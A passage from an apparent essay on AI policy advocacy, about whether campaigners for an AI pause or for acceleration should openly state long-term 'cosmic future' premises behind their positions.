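However, obstacles may slow AI's benefits more than its harms. A company needs regulatory approval to sell a drug, but an AI agent can break into a computer network without it. Kapoor and colleagues also cite their own tests, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents, as a sign that AI can't yet do open-ended research. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, because a different result would strengthen the case for limiting automated AI research.

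### What a speaker should say

The case for bringing up the cosmic future depends on whether the conclusion holds without it. An advocate who expects a two-year pause to raise the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points can leave out the far future, because that gain is large enough to justify the pause even if only people alive now count.

An advocate of a twenty-year pause who already puts that chance at 90% is basing the argument on future generations, and should say so and state roughly how long they expect civilization to last. They should also explain why they think the pause would help and why they expect the future to be good, because the longer the future, the more harm a mistake about either would do.

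Accelerationists should be equally open about their reasons. Those who want faster AI to cure diseases can talk about the diseases, but those who want it because they think machines should eventually replace biological humans in spreading through the galaxy need to tell the audience, since many people who would vote for better medicine would vote against replacing humans.

Whether to raise cosmic stakes also depends on the setting. A legislative hearing on inspections is a poor place to debate the moral status of digital minds, and a speaker can leave the subject out if it doesn't affect the recommendation. But if a legislator asks whether the speaker would still support the policy without the cosmic premise, the speaker should answer directly. In a philosophy seminar, or in a discussion of how much one generation should sacrifice for later ones, leaving the subject out would skip the main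 question.

Messages about jobs and children test well, but campaigners who use only those messages may win laws on retraining and children's chatbots that do nothing to slow the training of dangerous models. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners can also mention extinction without making people care less about immediate harms.

If campaigners hide the cosmic premise, listeners also can't judge the trade-off they are being asked to accept. A campaigner who privately counts trillions of future lives may support a pause that requires living people to give up far more than they would agree to. If those people find out later, they may stop trusting the campaigner's estimates of the danger, including any that were right.
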